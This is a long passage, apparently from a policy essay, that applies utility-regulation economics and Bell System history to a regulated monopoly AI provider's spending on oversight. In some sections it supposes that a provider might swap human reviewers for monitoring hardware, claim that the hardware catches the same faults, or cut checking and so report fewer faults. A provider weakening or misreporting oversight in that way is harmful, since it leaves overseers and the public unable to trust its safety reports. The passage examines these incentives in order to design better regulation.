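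The test favours Joskow's account less clearly than the paper suggests. The cost of capital rose during the 1970s, and the Averch-Johnson model also predicts that the bias will change when the gap between the allowed return and the cost of capital changes. Joskow's account also failed one part of the test. He had expected regulation to slow the companies' adoption of better technology more in the second period, but it appeared to slow it by 0.64 percentage points a year in the first period and 0.44 in the second.

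The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. Israilevich and Kowalewski acknowledged that the estimates looked too large, and an earlier study by Atkinson and Halvorsen, which used a similar method on companies across the country in 1970, put the loss at 9 per cent. Israilevich and Kowalewski attributed the difference to slower technical progress, which their own figures included. But the cost shares they report imply that the Ohio companies behaved as if capital were about ten times as expensive, relative to labour, as it really was. Such companies would use too little capital, which is the opposite of the Averch-Johnson effect. It is hard to believe that seven companies made a tenfold error over 18 years, so the formula may have been wrong.

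Lavado and Hua applied Courville's method to 26 power plants in the Philippines, using data for 2001. In their summary, published by the East-West Center in Hawaii, they report that all the plants had too much capital, by about 20 to 30 per cent. Their own results don't support this. Four plants had too little capital relative to fuel. When they compared capital with labour, every test statistic was below 0.004 in absolute value, and a convincing result would need to be around 1.7 or more. They also calculated that, on average, 72 per cent of a plant's spending was above the minimum cost, but warned that the figures were for theoretical purposes only.

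The Philippine plants were also a poor test of the effect. Most belonged to independent producers with long-term contracts, and some belonged to the government. Neither kind of owner has quite the same incentives as a private monopoly whose profit depends on its rate base.

### Allowed returns above the cost of capital

Recent research uses better data to study a somewhat different question. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, compared regulators' decisions on the return on equity, the part of a utility's allowed return that goes to shareholders, with estimates of what shareholders needed. Their data cover the significant rate cases of American electricity and gas utilities from 1980 to 2022, including 3,552 return-on-equity decisions.

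Their main estimate comes from the capital asset pricing model, a standard formula in finance:

cost of equity = risk-free rate + β × market risk premium

The risk-free rate is what investors earn on safe government bonds. The market risk premium is the extra return they expect from shares in general, and β measures how strongly one company's shares move with the market. If bonds pay 4 per cent, the premium is 5 per cent and a utility's β is 0.6, its shareholders need a return of 7 per cent. If the utility persuades its commission to use a β of 0.9, it gets 8.5 per cent.

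Dunkle Werner and Jarvis tried various assumptions of this kind and found that commissions had set shareholders' returns roughly one to five percentage points too high over the past three decades. Assumptions at the high end of industry practice reduced the gap to between half a point and two points. The gap was smallest, at no more than one point, under a rule like Vermont's, which moves the allowed return by half of any change in government bond yields. American returns were also up to four points higher than those in Britain, where networks still attracted enough investment.

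Part of the explanation is that a utility can open a rate case to seek a higher return as soon as its cost of capital rises, but has no reason to seek a lower one when it falls. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities went longer between rate cases when the existing return favoured them than when it didn't, so allowed returns rose quickly and fell slowly. Commissions also tended to round returns to whole numbers, although a fraction of a percentage point can be worth millions of dollars. They allowed about 0.3 percentage points less when they decided a case after a full hearing than when the parties settled.

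These generous returns seem to attract capital. When the gap between a utility's return on equity and its cost of equity widened by one percentage point, its capital was 3 to 4 per cent larger. In a later version, *Rate of return regulation revisited*, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026) put the figure at 2 to 4 per cent and wrote more cautiously that the higher return "corresponds to" the extra capital. That caution makes sense because comparing each utility with itself over time rules out permanent differences between companies, but not the possibility that a commission raised the return to get a company to build more.

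Dunkle Werner and Jarvis call the result potential evidence for the Averch-Johnson effect, in a field where reviewers had considered the evidence weak. It shows a company acting on the intuition behind the effect, but it conflicts with the 1962 model. In the model, a more generous return leads to less capital, as Petersen found, whereas in the newer data it goes with more. A model in which the commission constantly enforces its limit may poorly describe companies that can choose when to ask for new prices.

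The newer data also contradict Courville on where the bias should appear. The additional capital was mostly in local distribution networks, where he had assumed the company had little choice about how much to use. A distribution company may not be able to use equipment in place of many workers, but it can replace old wire sooner or build more capacity than it needs.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimated that excess returns had cost American customers an average of $7 billion a year, with a range from $3 billion to $11 billion. Most of this was the excess return itself, and they describe the additional investment as a largely "second order" problem. In the worked example above, the waste was also a small part of what customers overpaid.

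Ellis gives a much higher figure, about $50 billion a year, in his 2025 paper for the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against monopoly power. He starts from share prices. If a company earns exactly its cost of capital, investors should value it at about what shareholders have put into it. In late 2024, they valued American utilities at 2.3 times that amount. Ellis concludes that more than half of the utilities' expected profit of $71 billion, or about $40 billion, was excess, and adds the tax that customers pay on it to reach $50 billion.

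Ellis's figure is for a single recent year and includes tax, while the $7 billion is an average over three decades, so the two need not match. His method also attributes all of the companies' high share prices to excess returns, although share prices also reflect expected growth and about a tenth of the companies' revenue came from other businesses. Ellis considers both factors and thinks they matter little. His figure is best read as an advocate's upper estimate, but even at the low end of Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's range, customers overpay by billions.

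Ellis also compares investor-owned utilities with those owned by states and cities, which have no shareholders to reward. Over about 25 years, the capital invested for each unit of electricity rose more than two and a half times at the investor-owned companies and only 20 per cent at the public ones. One would expect such a difference if profit encouraged investment. But investor-owned companies may own different equipment or face different risks, such as wildfires, and a comparison of averages can't separate these causes.

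### Machines and reviewers at an AI provider

Nobody has observed an AI provider under rate-of-return regulation, so we can only infer how it would behave. The experience of power companies suggests that a generous return would lead the provider to shift spending towards whatever the commission counted as capital. It could then favour monitoring systems that run on its own hardware over human reviewers, whose wages are an operating expense.

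The earlier example, in which capital seems to cost 5 per cent, overstates the incentive to buy the monitoring hardware because it leaves out depreciation. Computer chips wear out or become obsolete quickly, and customers repay their purchase price without adding to shareholders' profit. Suppose $100 million of hardware lasts five years. In the first year it costs $27 million, made up of $20 million in depreciation and $7 million for the use of investors' money. A company that acts as if capital cost 5 per cent treats that first-year cost as $25 million, which is about 7 per cent too low. For a $100 million building that lasts 40 years, the company would treat a first-year cost of $9.5 million as $7.5 million, which is 21 per cent too low.

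With the output formula used earlier, the five-year hardware would lead the company to use about 4 per cent more capital than it should, compared with 18 per cent when there was no depreciation. Depreciation therefore makes the Averch-Johnson effect a smaller worry for AI monitoring. But the formula assumes that people and machines are imperfect substitutes, each becoming more useful as it becomes scarcer. If a company believes that software can do a reviewer's whole job, even a small discount can lead it to replace reviewers with a system that costs more. The company would replace a team of reviewers costing $26 million a year with the $27 million system, because it would treat the system as costing $25 million.

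Replacing the reviewers with the system might be harmless if it caught the same faults. But the company would have a financial reason to report that it did, and the people who might have shown otherwise would be gone.

The bias toward capital spending could also help some kinds of oversight. Protecting a model from theft may require secure buildings and specialised equipment, and long safety tests may require reserve computing power. A company that profits from capital spending would be more willing to propose these investments than one that only recovers their cost, though the consumer advocate might still object to the expense.

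A larger concern is that a return above the cost of capital would reward the company for training bigger models sooner, even without competitors. The most valuable assets in its rate base would be data centres and, if the commission counted them as investments, the models themselves. If more capable systems are harder to make safe, as they can be in Jensen and colleagues' model, a regulated monopoly could increase the need for the oversight it pays for.

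A commission might offer a bonus for good oversight to offset this, but the bonus would have to compete with the profit on capital. If the cost of capital were 7 per cent and the allowed return 9 per cent, another $10 billion of data centres would bring shareholders about $200 million a year more than the return they require. Commissions offer electricity companies bonuses for energy efficiency and similar aims, and Ellis says these have a mixed record at best because ordinary investment is so profitable.

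### One return on total spending

The most direct remedy is to lower the allowed return to the cost of capital, as Ellis wants legislatures to require. This would remove most of what customers overpay, but it would also leave the company little reason to spend on capital or anything else. If a commission aimed for the exact cost and set the return slightly too low, it would discourage investment that customers need. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis discuss rules that adjust the return automatically when interest rates change, more financial expertise for commissions, and changes to the timing of cases.

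Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, stopped treating capital and operating expenses differently. It sets an allowance for a network company's total expenditure, or *totex*. A fixed share of that spending goes into the rate base, whatever the company buys, and customers pay the rest in the same year.

Suppose a commission for AI allowed a provider to spend $1 billion on oversight and put 70 per cent of that spending into the rate base. Whether the provider bought reviewers' time or monitoring hardware, $700 million would go into the rate base and customers would pay the other $300 million immediately. With an allowed return two percentage points above the cost of capital, shareholders would gain $14 million in the first year in both cases. The company would have no reason to choose the hardware unless it did the job better or more cheaply.

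Ofgem introduced totex for the energy networks from 2013 under a system of price controls called RIIO. *Incentive Regulation of Electricity and Gas Networks in the UK* (2026) covers RIIO's first two rounds. In the first round, many companies spent less than their allowances and earned more than Ofgem had expected. They may have found cheaper ways of working, but Ofgem may also have set the allowances too high. Ofgem introduced longer price controls and payments for good service at the same time as totex, so it is unclear how much totex itself reduced spending.

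Totex can also reward a company for cutting oversight. To encourage savings, the British regulator lets network companies keep part of whatever they don't spend. If an AI provider kept half of its savings and cut its $1 billion oversight budget by $400 million, it would gain $200 million, even if it had saved the money by checking less. A power network that neglects its lines will eventually have more blackouts, which a regulator can count and penalise, but an AI provider that stopped looking for dangerous faults might report fewer of them.

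A commission could put the reviewers' wages in a one-way balancing account. But if the hardware stayed under totex, the company would earn a return on part of its spending on machines and none on its spending on people, which is the bias totex was supposed to remove. The account would need to cover both, with the same share of each going into the rate base and any unspent money returning to customers.

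## What did the Bell System's monopoly pay for?

The Bell System, a group of companies controlled by the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), ran most of the American telephone network until 1984. For about seventy years it was a regulated monopoly, and its customers' bills supported Bell Labs, the laboratory that invented the transistor. It is therefore a natural precedent for asking an AI provider's customers to pay for oversight. At the end of 1983, the Bell System had assets of $150 billion, more than General Motors, Ford, General Electric, IBM, Xerox and Coca-Cola combined, according to American Heritage's *Breaking the Connection*.

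### How the telephone became a regulated monopoly

AT&T's first monopoly came from Alexander Graham Bell's patents, which expired in 1893 and 1894. Independent companies then entered the business, and the telephone spread much faster. Gabel, in *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920*, reports that the number of telephones grew by an average of 6.3 per cent a year in the last decade of the patents, and by 18 to 48 per cent in the years he lists between 1895 and 1905. Bell's average revenue per telephone fell from $88 in 1895 to $43 in 1907, when the independents had 3.0 million telephones and Bell had 3.1 million.

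Competition was inconvenient for customers, because Bell refused to connect its exchanges to those of its rivals. In 1902, 451 of the 1,002 larger towns with service had two or more telephone companies. A shopkeeper who wanted to reach everyone with a telephone in such a town needed at least two telephones.

Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, argued that one company should connect everybody, because a telephone is worth more to its owner when it can reach more people. He also argued that public regulation should replace competition, and he began buying up independent telephone companies.

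Gabel, a federal official who thought competition had served customers better than regulation, doubted that duplication had cost much. Most independents had built next to Bell's territory rather than inside it, and he estimated that a telephone and its wiring made up less than a tenth of the investment needed to serve a customer. Vail pointed out that Bell's prices had fallen about as much in towns where it had no rival as in towns where it had one, and he attributed the drop to the company's own savings. Gabel replied that Bell had shown no comparable savings while its patents protected it. Bell may also have cut prices in some towns to keep rivals out, in which case Vail's comparison would understate the effect of competition.

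The Justice Department objected to Vail's purchases, and in December 1913 an AT&T vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the attorney general offering a settlement. In the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T promised to sell its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies without federal approval, and let independents connect to its long-distance lines. In return, the government left the rest of the system intact. The independents survived, mostly in places where Bell did not operate, and their share of the country's telephones eventually settled at about 15 per cent.

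The Communications Act of 1934 put interstate telephone service under a new Federal Communications Commission (FCC), while state commissions continued to set local prices. Companies had to serve anyone who made a reasonable request, at just and reasonable prices, and needed the FCC's permission to build new interstate lines. AT&T's position in long-distance service depended on the FCC's willingness to refuse other applicants and on AT&T's control of the local lines that any rival would need to reach customers. The Act did not make AT&T the only lawful long-distance company.

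Neither bargain required AT&T to run a research laboratory. According to Gabel, the company did little fundamental research before 1907 and relied on buying patents. An undertaker invented the automatic switch, and a Columbia University professor invented the coil that made long-distance calls practical. Vail wanted AT&T to have its own technical staff because he thought the company had to control the many small inventions that a telephone exchange needed. He called this "occupying the field".

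### The licence fee

AT&T and its manufacturing company, Western Electric, jointly owned Bell Labs, which opened in 1925. Telephone customers in California helped fund Bell Labs in two ways. The local company, Pacific Telephone, passed part of each bill to AT&T as a licence fee, and AT&T spent some of that on research. Pacific also bought equipment from Western Electric, which paid Bell Labs to develop it and recovered the cost in its prices.

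The licence fee was an operating expense, but Western Electric's equipment went into Pacific's rate base and earned a return. AT&T could therefore profit from an invention twice, once when Western Electric sold the equipment and again when the local company installed it.

For most of its history the fee was a fixed percentage of each local company's revenue. Pacific paid 1½ per cent from 1929, and AT&T could raise the rate with four months' notice, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 42529* (1949). AT&T cut the rate to 1 per cent in October 1948 and kept it there until October 1974. After that, AT&T divided its actual costs among the local companies each year.

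A percentage of revenue gives a laboratory a steady income that grows with the business, and managers don't have to justify every project to a regulator. But that income depends little on how much work needs doing. California's commission noticed in the 1940s that three increases in telephone prices had raised Pacific's fee by about $330,000 a year, with no appreciable increase in what AT&T did for the company. A levy on an AI provider's revenue would likewise rise when the provider sold more of a harmless model, and it might not rise when a small product became dangerous.

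The commission wanted to replace the percentage with a share of AT&T's costs, but its staff and AT&T disagreed about what those costs were. Pacific paid $2.8 million for its California business in 1946. The commission's staff put the proper charge at $2.4 million, while AT&T's witness put it at more than $4 million. The witness had included a return on $173 million of AT&T's capital, most of it money that AT&T held ready in case the local companies needed cash. The commission thought customers should not pay that return through operating expenses, because AT&T was acting as an investor.

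In April 1948 the commission ordered Pacific to propose a new arrangement for the fee it paid AT&T. Pacific asked AT&T, which refused to accept less than it was already getting. When the commission demanded that Pacific show why it should not stop paying altogether, AT&T lowered the fee from 1½ to 1 per cent, on a slightly larger base of revenue.

The fee rose after AT&T began basing it on costs in 1974. Pacific paid $29.6 million that year, $46.7 million in 1975 and $69.4 million in 1977, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979). AT&T now charged for its recorded costs plus a return on the capital it used to provide the services, less its income from patents. The old percentage may have been too low to cover the work, as AT&T had claimed since the 1940s. AT&T may also have had less reason to economise once it could bill the local companies for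 whatever it spent.

### How much research customers bought

Bell Labs mainly did development. *Memories* (Noll, 2015), an account by an engineer who worked there in the 1960s, puts the Labs' staff at more than 14,000 in 1965 and more than 24,000 in 1981. Only about 6 per cent worked in the formal research area, but research took about 12 per cent of the budget because some development departments did research too.

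In the mid-1960s the Bell System spent about 2.8 per cent of its revenue on research and development, including about 0.3 per cent on research, so about $2.80 of every $100 in telephone bills went to research and development. Because the network was so large, even small percentages came to a great deal of money. In 1982 the local companies paid AT&T $464.5 million under the licence contract for fundamental research and systems engineering alone.

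The monopoly paid for the research at Bell Labs that produced the transistor in 1947, for which three Labs scientists won the Nobel Prize in Physics. American Heritage calls the transistor probably the most celebrated advance associated with the Labs and traces the computer industry to it. Bell Labs scientists also founded information theory and radio astronomy. Noll gives much of the credit to the monopoly, because he thinks it left people free to pursue research that might not pay off for many years.

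But AT&T also had commercial reasons to pay for research outside telephony, and some of the research that looked most generous was part of its defence of its monopoly. In a 1927 memorandum that Gabel quotes, the AT&T manager J. E. Otterson worried that companies in neighbouring fields might "intrude upon the telephone field". He recommended continuing research in the "no man's land" between those fields and telephony, so that AT&T would always have patents and technical results to trade.

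The monopoly also felt little pressure to improve its services quickly, and it adopted some of Bell Labs' inventions late or never, as the National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) notes. Until the government intervened, AT&T banned customers from attaching other firms' equipment. Similarly, an AI provider sheltered from competition might employ excellent evaluators and publish their findings, yet be slow to change its models in response.

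Noll describes a smaller problem with annual budgets at Bell Labs. Departments lost their equipment money if they had not ordered and received the goods by the end of the year. This could set off what he calls a "spending orgy", and managers sometimes knowingly let suppliers ship empty boxes so that a department could keep its money. A one-way balancing account could tempt an AI provider's managers in the same way.

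### What regulators could see

State commissions mostly tried to keep customers from paying for things that benefited AT&T's shareholders. California's commission did not carry out what it called its first really complete investigation of the licence contract until about half a century after Pacific began paying the 1½ per cent fee. Two accountants worked on it for about two years. Besides spending on the laboratory, the commission reviewed spending on marketing, public relations, AT&T's office in Washington and the defence of a federal antitrust suit.

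The hardest question was which research telephone customers should pay for. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission objected that licence fees were funding the development of products that Western Electric sold in competition with other manufacturers. Those manufacturers had to include development costs in their prices, whereas Western Electric could pass some of its costs on to telephone customers. Pacific replied that customers benefited when the equipment brought in more revenue. The commission agreed with its staff that this "captive" funding mainly benefited Western Electric and AT&T's shareholders.

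The state's Supreme Court ruled in 1950 that the commission could not order Pacific to stop paying AT&T, which owned about 90 per cent of Pacific's shares. The commission could only refuse to count the fee as an expense when it set Pacific's prices. Pacific would still pay the full fee, but its shareholders would bear the cost of any part the commission disallowed. Kansas regulators also disallowed part of Southwestern Bell's payment to AT&T. That dispute went to court, and Judge Abbott wrote the opinion.

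A commission regulating an AI provider would face the same difficulty. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may reduce the risk of accidents, but it also makes the model easier to sell, so the provider might have done much of it anyway.

### Long-distance calls and the local line

The licence fee was a small transfer compared with the transfer between long-distance and local customers. The wire from a house to the telephone exchange carries both kinds of call, and it costs about the same however many calls the household makes. Regulators therefore had to decide how to divide its cost between the two services.

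Over several decades, American regulators shifted more of the cost of local lines onto long-distance calls. Better technology was making those calls much cheaper to carry, so regulators could add this cost without an obvious price increase. Suppose a line costs $20 a month and long-distance calls account for 10 per cent of the time it is used. If regulators divide the cost by use, long-distance charges cover $2 and local charges cover $18. If they instead assign 25 per cent to long distance, long-distance charges rise to $5 and the local bill can fall by $3.

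Economists usually call this a cross-subsidy, because connecting a customer creates the cost of the line, whether or not the customer ever calls another state. Defenders of the arrangement answer that a long-distance call needs a local line at each end, so long-distance callers should pay part of the cost of both. Either way, AT&T could collect the money only while those callers had no cheaper company to use.

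Prices after the break-up suggest how much long-distance callers had been contributing to local service. According to a January 1987 press report collected by the Congressional Research Service (1987), long-distance prices had fallen 30 per cent since 1984. By then the FCC had moved part of the cost of local lines to a fixed charge of $2 a month on every customer. It estimated that anyone who spent at least $4.65 a month on long-distance calls would still save money on calls to other states. A Consumer Federation of America survey found that residential customers' savings had not made up for higher local prices. Both claims could be right, because many households made few long-distance calls. Competition and better equipment were also lowering prices, so the old subsidy explains only part of the 30 per cent fall.

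The Bell System also had a reputation for reliability. Noll remembers Western Electric telephones as rarely breaking, and the Labs' engineers aimed to keep their first electronic exchanges from being out of service for more than two hours in forty years, or about three minutes a year. AT&T had a reason to build sturdy telephones because it leased them to customers and had to repair the ones that failed. No rival ran a comparable national network at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the monopoly contributed and how much good engineering and leasing would have achieved without it.

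### The 1956 decree

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric for monopolising telephone equipment. The department wanted AT&T to sell Western Electric, which would have separated the company that made the equipment from the companies that bought it, but it settled for much less seven years later.

Harold Greene, the federal judge who later oversaw the break-up, recounts a congressional committee's findings about the case in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (Greene, 1983). In 1952 the president of Bell Labs asked the Defense Department to help suspend the case until the end of the Korean War. The following year the defence secretary sent the attorney general a letter that AT&T had written, warning that separating Western Electric would disrupt critical military projects. According to a memorandum by AT&T's general counsel, the attorney general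 told him that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case".

Bell Labs had done important military work, including early radar, so the warning may have been partly true. But the research that customers paid for also gave AT&T powerful allies. A monopoly AI provider that tested models for the armed forces, or ran systems they relied on, would have the same protection if a regulator or court later wanted to restructure it.

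The settlement, a consent decree approved on 24 January 1956, did not break up AT&T but confined it to common-carrier communications, meaning regulated services offered to the public. Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that the Bell System used. AT&T therefore could not use its telephone income to take over the young computer industry, although its laboratory had invented the transistor.

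AT&T also had to license its existing patents free of charge and later ones for a reasonable royalty. *Background on Bell Labs and impact on patents produced after 1956*, a post on a computing-history mailing list, notes that the free licences excluded a few large companies, including RCA and General Electric, and that AT&T had itself offered in 1954 to license all its patents for reasonable royalties. According to PBS (1999), the company had begun selling transistor licences for $25,000 each in late 1951 and had invited the buyers to a symposium on the technology. Bell Labs' president thought that the transistor would improve faster if many laboratories worked on it, and that AT&T would eventually benefit.

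*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) tested how the free licensing of Bell's patents under the 1956 decree affected later inventors. It used exact matching to compare Bell's patents with similar patents belonging to other owners, because invention in electronics was growing anyway and could have raised the number of inventions that built on Bell's patents even without the decree. If other inventors began to build more on Bell's patents than on the matched ones after the decree, the free licences were the likely reason.

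They found a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications. The rest of the Bell monopoly may explain the difference, because the decree let Bell's local companies keep buying their switches from Western Electric. A company that used Bell's patents to make a better telephone switch therefore had few potential customers, while one that made a better hearing aid could sell it to anyone.

The study measures what happened when outsiders gained access to existing inventions. It does not show that a competitive industry would have produced fewer of them. Still, it suggests that a government could shelter an AI provider from competition on the condition that its customers pay for research into testing and monitoring and that anyone can use the results. AT&T could give away its patents with little harm to Bell Labs because telephone customers were paying for the research.

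### MCI and the break-up

Microwave radio could carry long-distance calls between towers without thousands of miles of copper wire, so a new company no longer needed AT&T's scale to connect two cities. In August 1969 the FCC approved an application from Microwave Communications Inc., later known as MCI, over the objections of AT&T and Western Union. MCI began with private lines for businesses between Chicago and St Louis, and in the 1970s it moved into ordinary long-distance calls.

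MCI did not have to support local service to the same extent as AT&T. Suppose a call costs 10 cents to carry and AT&T charges 25 cents, of which 15 cents goes towards local lines. A rival with the same costs that contributes only 5 cents can charge 20 cents and make a profit of 5 cents. AT&T then has to lower its price or lose the call. If it matches the 20 cents, its contribution to local lines falls from 15 cents to 10. The rival can win customers this way even if it is somewhat worse at running a telephone network.

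MCI still needed Bell's local companies to connect its calls, and they had good reason to make that difficult. *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (Greene, 1987), a later opinion, explains that control of local lines and switches let the Bell System obstruct its long-distance competitors and subsidise one activity with the profits of another. The Justice Department sued again in November 1974. The trial began in January 1981. After eleven months and some 350 witnesses, the two sides announced a settlement on 8 January 1982, when the trial was within weeks of its end.

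On 1 January 1984, AT&T gave up its 22 local companies, which held about three-quarters of its assets. These became seven regional companies, which had to offer every long-distance company the same connections and prices as AT&T. AT&T kept long distance, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs, and was no longer bound by the 1956 restrictions.

AT&T agreed to this before the judge had ruled. *Winning by Losing*, a 1983 article by Paul MacAvoy and Kenneth Robinson, argues that competitors' entry had already made the old structure unprofitable for the company. The example above shows how that could happen. While AT&T owned the local companies, regulators expected its long-distance prices to support them, but every increase in those prices made MCI's offer more attractive. Giving up the local companies freed AT&T from that obligation and let it compete on price. AT&T also gained the right to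 enter the computer business, which it wanted.

Greene also thought AT&T was tired of fighting in courts, in Congress and before regulators, and was willing to give up its local monopolies for the chance to compete elsewhere. AT&T may have been right that the old arrangement could not last, but Noll, looking back thirty years later, thinks it kept the wrong businesses. It gave up profitable local businesses and kept Western Electric, which had become a costly liability. He calls this "perhaps the biggest strategic blunder of all time". In 2005 one of the former local companies bought AT&T and took its name.

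### Research after the monopoly

The break-up ended the licence fee. The settlement required AT&T to keep providing the local companies with research and other technical help until September 1987, so that they would not lose support abruptly. The seven regional companies also set up a joint laboratory, Bell Communications Research, and some of Bell Labs' staff moved there.

Noll (1987), in *Bell system R&D activities*, compared the combined successor laboratories with the old Bell Labs and found no major change in staff or funding after the breakup. He was more worried about the future, because competition might make AT&T's research more secretive and its funding less stable. Three years was also too short to show much, since laboratories have long projects and staff who are expensive to replace, and AT&T was still a very large company.

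Noll (1991), in *The future of AT&T Bell Labs and telecommunications research*, wrote that Bell Labs was a costly place to develop products and that its products did not seem competitive in price or features. He thought it unfair for AT&T to keep paying for most of the research in an industry it no longer controlled. He proposed a national research institute funded by a tax on the gross revenue of every telephone service provider. The United States never set one up, though it later used a levy on telecommunications companies to support universal service.

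In 1996 AT&T separated its manufacturing business into a new company, Lucent, which took the Bell Labs name with it. AT&T formed another laboratory for itself. The French company Alcatel bought Lucent in 2006. Noll later judged that it became difficult to preserve long-term research on the old scale without the monopoly.

The break-up's effect on American innovation as a whole is less certain. Lower prices and open connections helped companies that the Bell System had kept out, but the research that Bell Labs used to share became more fragmented. Studies generally found that competition raised productivity in telecommunications, although the break-up itself seems to have held it back. Computers and optical fibre were changing the industry at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of any change in invention the break-up caused.

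The licence fee lasted for decades but ended suddenly once competitors could enter the market, which is the important point for AI oversight. The fee survived an antitrust suit and decades of complaints from state commissions because nobody could buy local telephone service without paying it. The subsidy from long-distance calls was just as secure until MCI offered customers a way to avoid most of it. If an AI provider had to add the cost of oversight to its prices, customers could avoid that charge by using a foreign provider or by running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are published, on their own computers. A cheaper model would only have to be good enough for them to switch.

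Bell Labs also differed from AI oversight in whom it served. AT&T chose to pay for research because it improved the network, supplied Western Electric with products and gave the company patents to trade. Oversight sometimes helps an AI provider too, for example when evaluators find a fault that would have driven customers away. But an evaluator may conclude that the provider should withdraw its most profitable model, and nothing in the licence contract required Bell Labs to give AT&T that sort of advice.

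## Do sheltered utilities deliver more safety and reliability?

A monopoly's customers can pay for research, as they did at Bell Labs. But AI oversight is supposed to make a product safer, and protecting a company from competition doesn't reliably do that. American nuclear reactors ran more of the time after utilities sold them to companies that had to compete, and the available measures of safety did not get worse. Service seems to suffer when a regulator caps prices without setting quality standards. The case for protection is stronger for research, because electric utilities cut their research as competition approached.

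### How a monopolist chooses quality

Economists would treat oversight as part of a product's quality, along with speed and reliability. Spence's *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) explains why a monopoly may choose the wrong quality. A company that charges everyone the same price has to focus on the customers closest to leaving, because they limit how much it can charge. It can't learn from prices how much an improvement is worth to the customers who would stay anyway.

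Suppose an unregulated electricity company has a million customers and could prevent storm damage by burying its lines, at a cost of $3 per customer per month. The average customer would pay $5 a month for this, but the customers closest to leaving would pay only $1. The company can raise its price by only $1 without losing them, so it would collect $1 million a month for work that costs $3 million. It therefore doesn't bury the lines, although doing so would be worth $5 million a month to its customers.

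The company can also provide too much quality. Suppose the customers closest to leaving would pay $5 a month for an improvement, but the average customer would pay only $2. If the company has a million customers and raises everyone's price by $5, it can profit from spending $3 million a month on an improvement worth $2 million to them.

For a given number of customers, N, the monopolist improves quality until

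N × m = c

where m is what a little more quality is worth to the customer closest to leaving, and c is the cost of providing it to everyone. The best level for customers and company together is where

N × a = c

with a standing for what the average customer would pay. The monopolist supplies too little quality if m is less than a, and too much if m is greater. A regulator who wants to correct the error has to find out a, which prices don't reveal.

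When the price is fixed, a company gains from better service only through the new customers it attracts. If burying the lines brought in 10,000 new customers, each worth $20 a month above the cost of supplying them, the company would gain $200,000 a month and spend $3 million. It would stop improving its service when the gain from new customers just covered the cost, even though its existing customers would benefit from more. Beil, Kaserman and Ford (1995), in *Entry and Product Quality Under Price Regulation*, trace this result to a footnote in Spence's article and note that it has served as an argument for regulating quality as well as price.

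Spence suggested that rate-of-return regulation may work better when quality can vary, because the Averch-Johnson effect makes capital look cheaper to the company than it is. Suppose burying the lines takes $500 million of capital and would let the company collect another $30 million a year. At a true cost of capital of 7 per cent, ignoring depreciation, the work costs $35 million a year, so an unregulated monopolist would refuse. A regulated company that acts as if capital cost 5 per cent treats the cost as $25 million and goes ahead. The bias towards capital then offsets the monopolist's tendency to provide too little quality.

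Besanko (1988), in *Rate of Return Regulation and Product Variety*, found that under plausible assumptions about technology, rate-of-return regulation raises the quality offered to every customer, and raises it above the best level for some, though customers as a group still gain.

### Whether oversight takes capital

The argument depends on higher quality requiring more capital. *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (1988) considers a monopolist that sells better and worse versions of a product to different customers. Rate-of-return regulation raises the quality of both versions if the better one is more capital-intensive, and lowers the quality of both if the worse one is.

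Rate-of-return regulation could encourage better or worse AI oversight, because it rewards capital spending. Protecting a model from theft relies heavily on capital, so the regulation would encourage it. But if the best way to find faults is to have skilled people examine a model for weeks, and the cheaper, lower-quality way is to run automatic checks on the company's own machines, the regulation would encourage the automatic checks because they use more capital. Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* points out a similar problem for electricity companies, which earn a profit on capital investments but not on tree trimming, though trimming may do as much to prevent power cuts.

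Nobody yet knows what mix of people and machines oversight will need. AI systems may do much of the checking of other AI systems, which would make good oversight more capital-intensive if the provider owned the computers. If the provider rented them, the commission might treat the rent as an operating expense, in which case the incentive would disappear.

A more basic problem is that Spence's average includes only customers, but AI oversight also protects people who never bought anything from the provider. A commission would have to require that protection separately.

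A regulator would also need a way to tell good oversight from bad. Pflum, an economist writing about health care, argues that minimum standards may be impractical where a regulator can't easily define or measure quality, and that rate-of-return regulation may be impractical where a company can easily disguise the cost of treating a particular patient. An AI provider could disguise the cost of oversight in much the same way.

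### Price caps

A *price cap* is a limit on prices that a regulator sets for several years, often five. In a common version, the limit rises each year by the rate of inflation minus the percentage the regulator expects the company to save. If inflation is 3 per cent and the expected saving is 1 per cent, the company may raise its prices by 2 per cent, whatever happens to its costs.

Under rate-of-return regulation, the commission eventually lowers prices when costs fall. A price cap lets the company keep what it saves until the next review, so it has a stronger reason to cut costs. According to MIT CEEPR (2023), an energy policy research centre, regulators set the cap below the prices they would have allowed under rate-of-return regulation, so customers receive part of the expected saving in advance. Some regulators also require *earnings sharing*, in which customers receive part of any earnings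 above a set threshold and cover part of any shortfall below another.

The company can also save money by letting its service deteriorate. Suppose an electricity company with a five-year cap spends $100 million a year on trimming trees, and cuts this by $20 million a year, saving $100 million over the five years. Branches take time to grow, so the extra power cuts begin only in the fourth year, and the company spends an extra $15 million on repairs in each of the last two years. It still gains $70 million, or $35 million if it has to share half of its gains, while its customers bear the losses from the power cuts.

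*Section II. Incentive regulation* (2013), a survey of the research, warns that service quality and infrastructure development may both suffer under a price cap. A regulator can respond by setting service standards and charging the company when it misses them. In the example, the charge would have to exceed $70 million to make the cut unprofitable.

The form of the penalty also matters. Weisman, an economist at Kansas State University, found in 2002 that a penalty taken as a share of revenue can make service worse. Suppose a company could spend $10 million on better service and bring in $10.5 million more revenue. If the regulator takes 10 per cent of revenue as a penalty for poor service, and the improvement is too small to lower that rate, the company would keep only $9.45 million of the new revenue and lose money by improving. A penalty of 10 per cent of profit would leave it with $450,000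 of the $500,000 gain, so the improvement would still be profitable.

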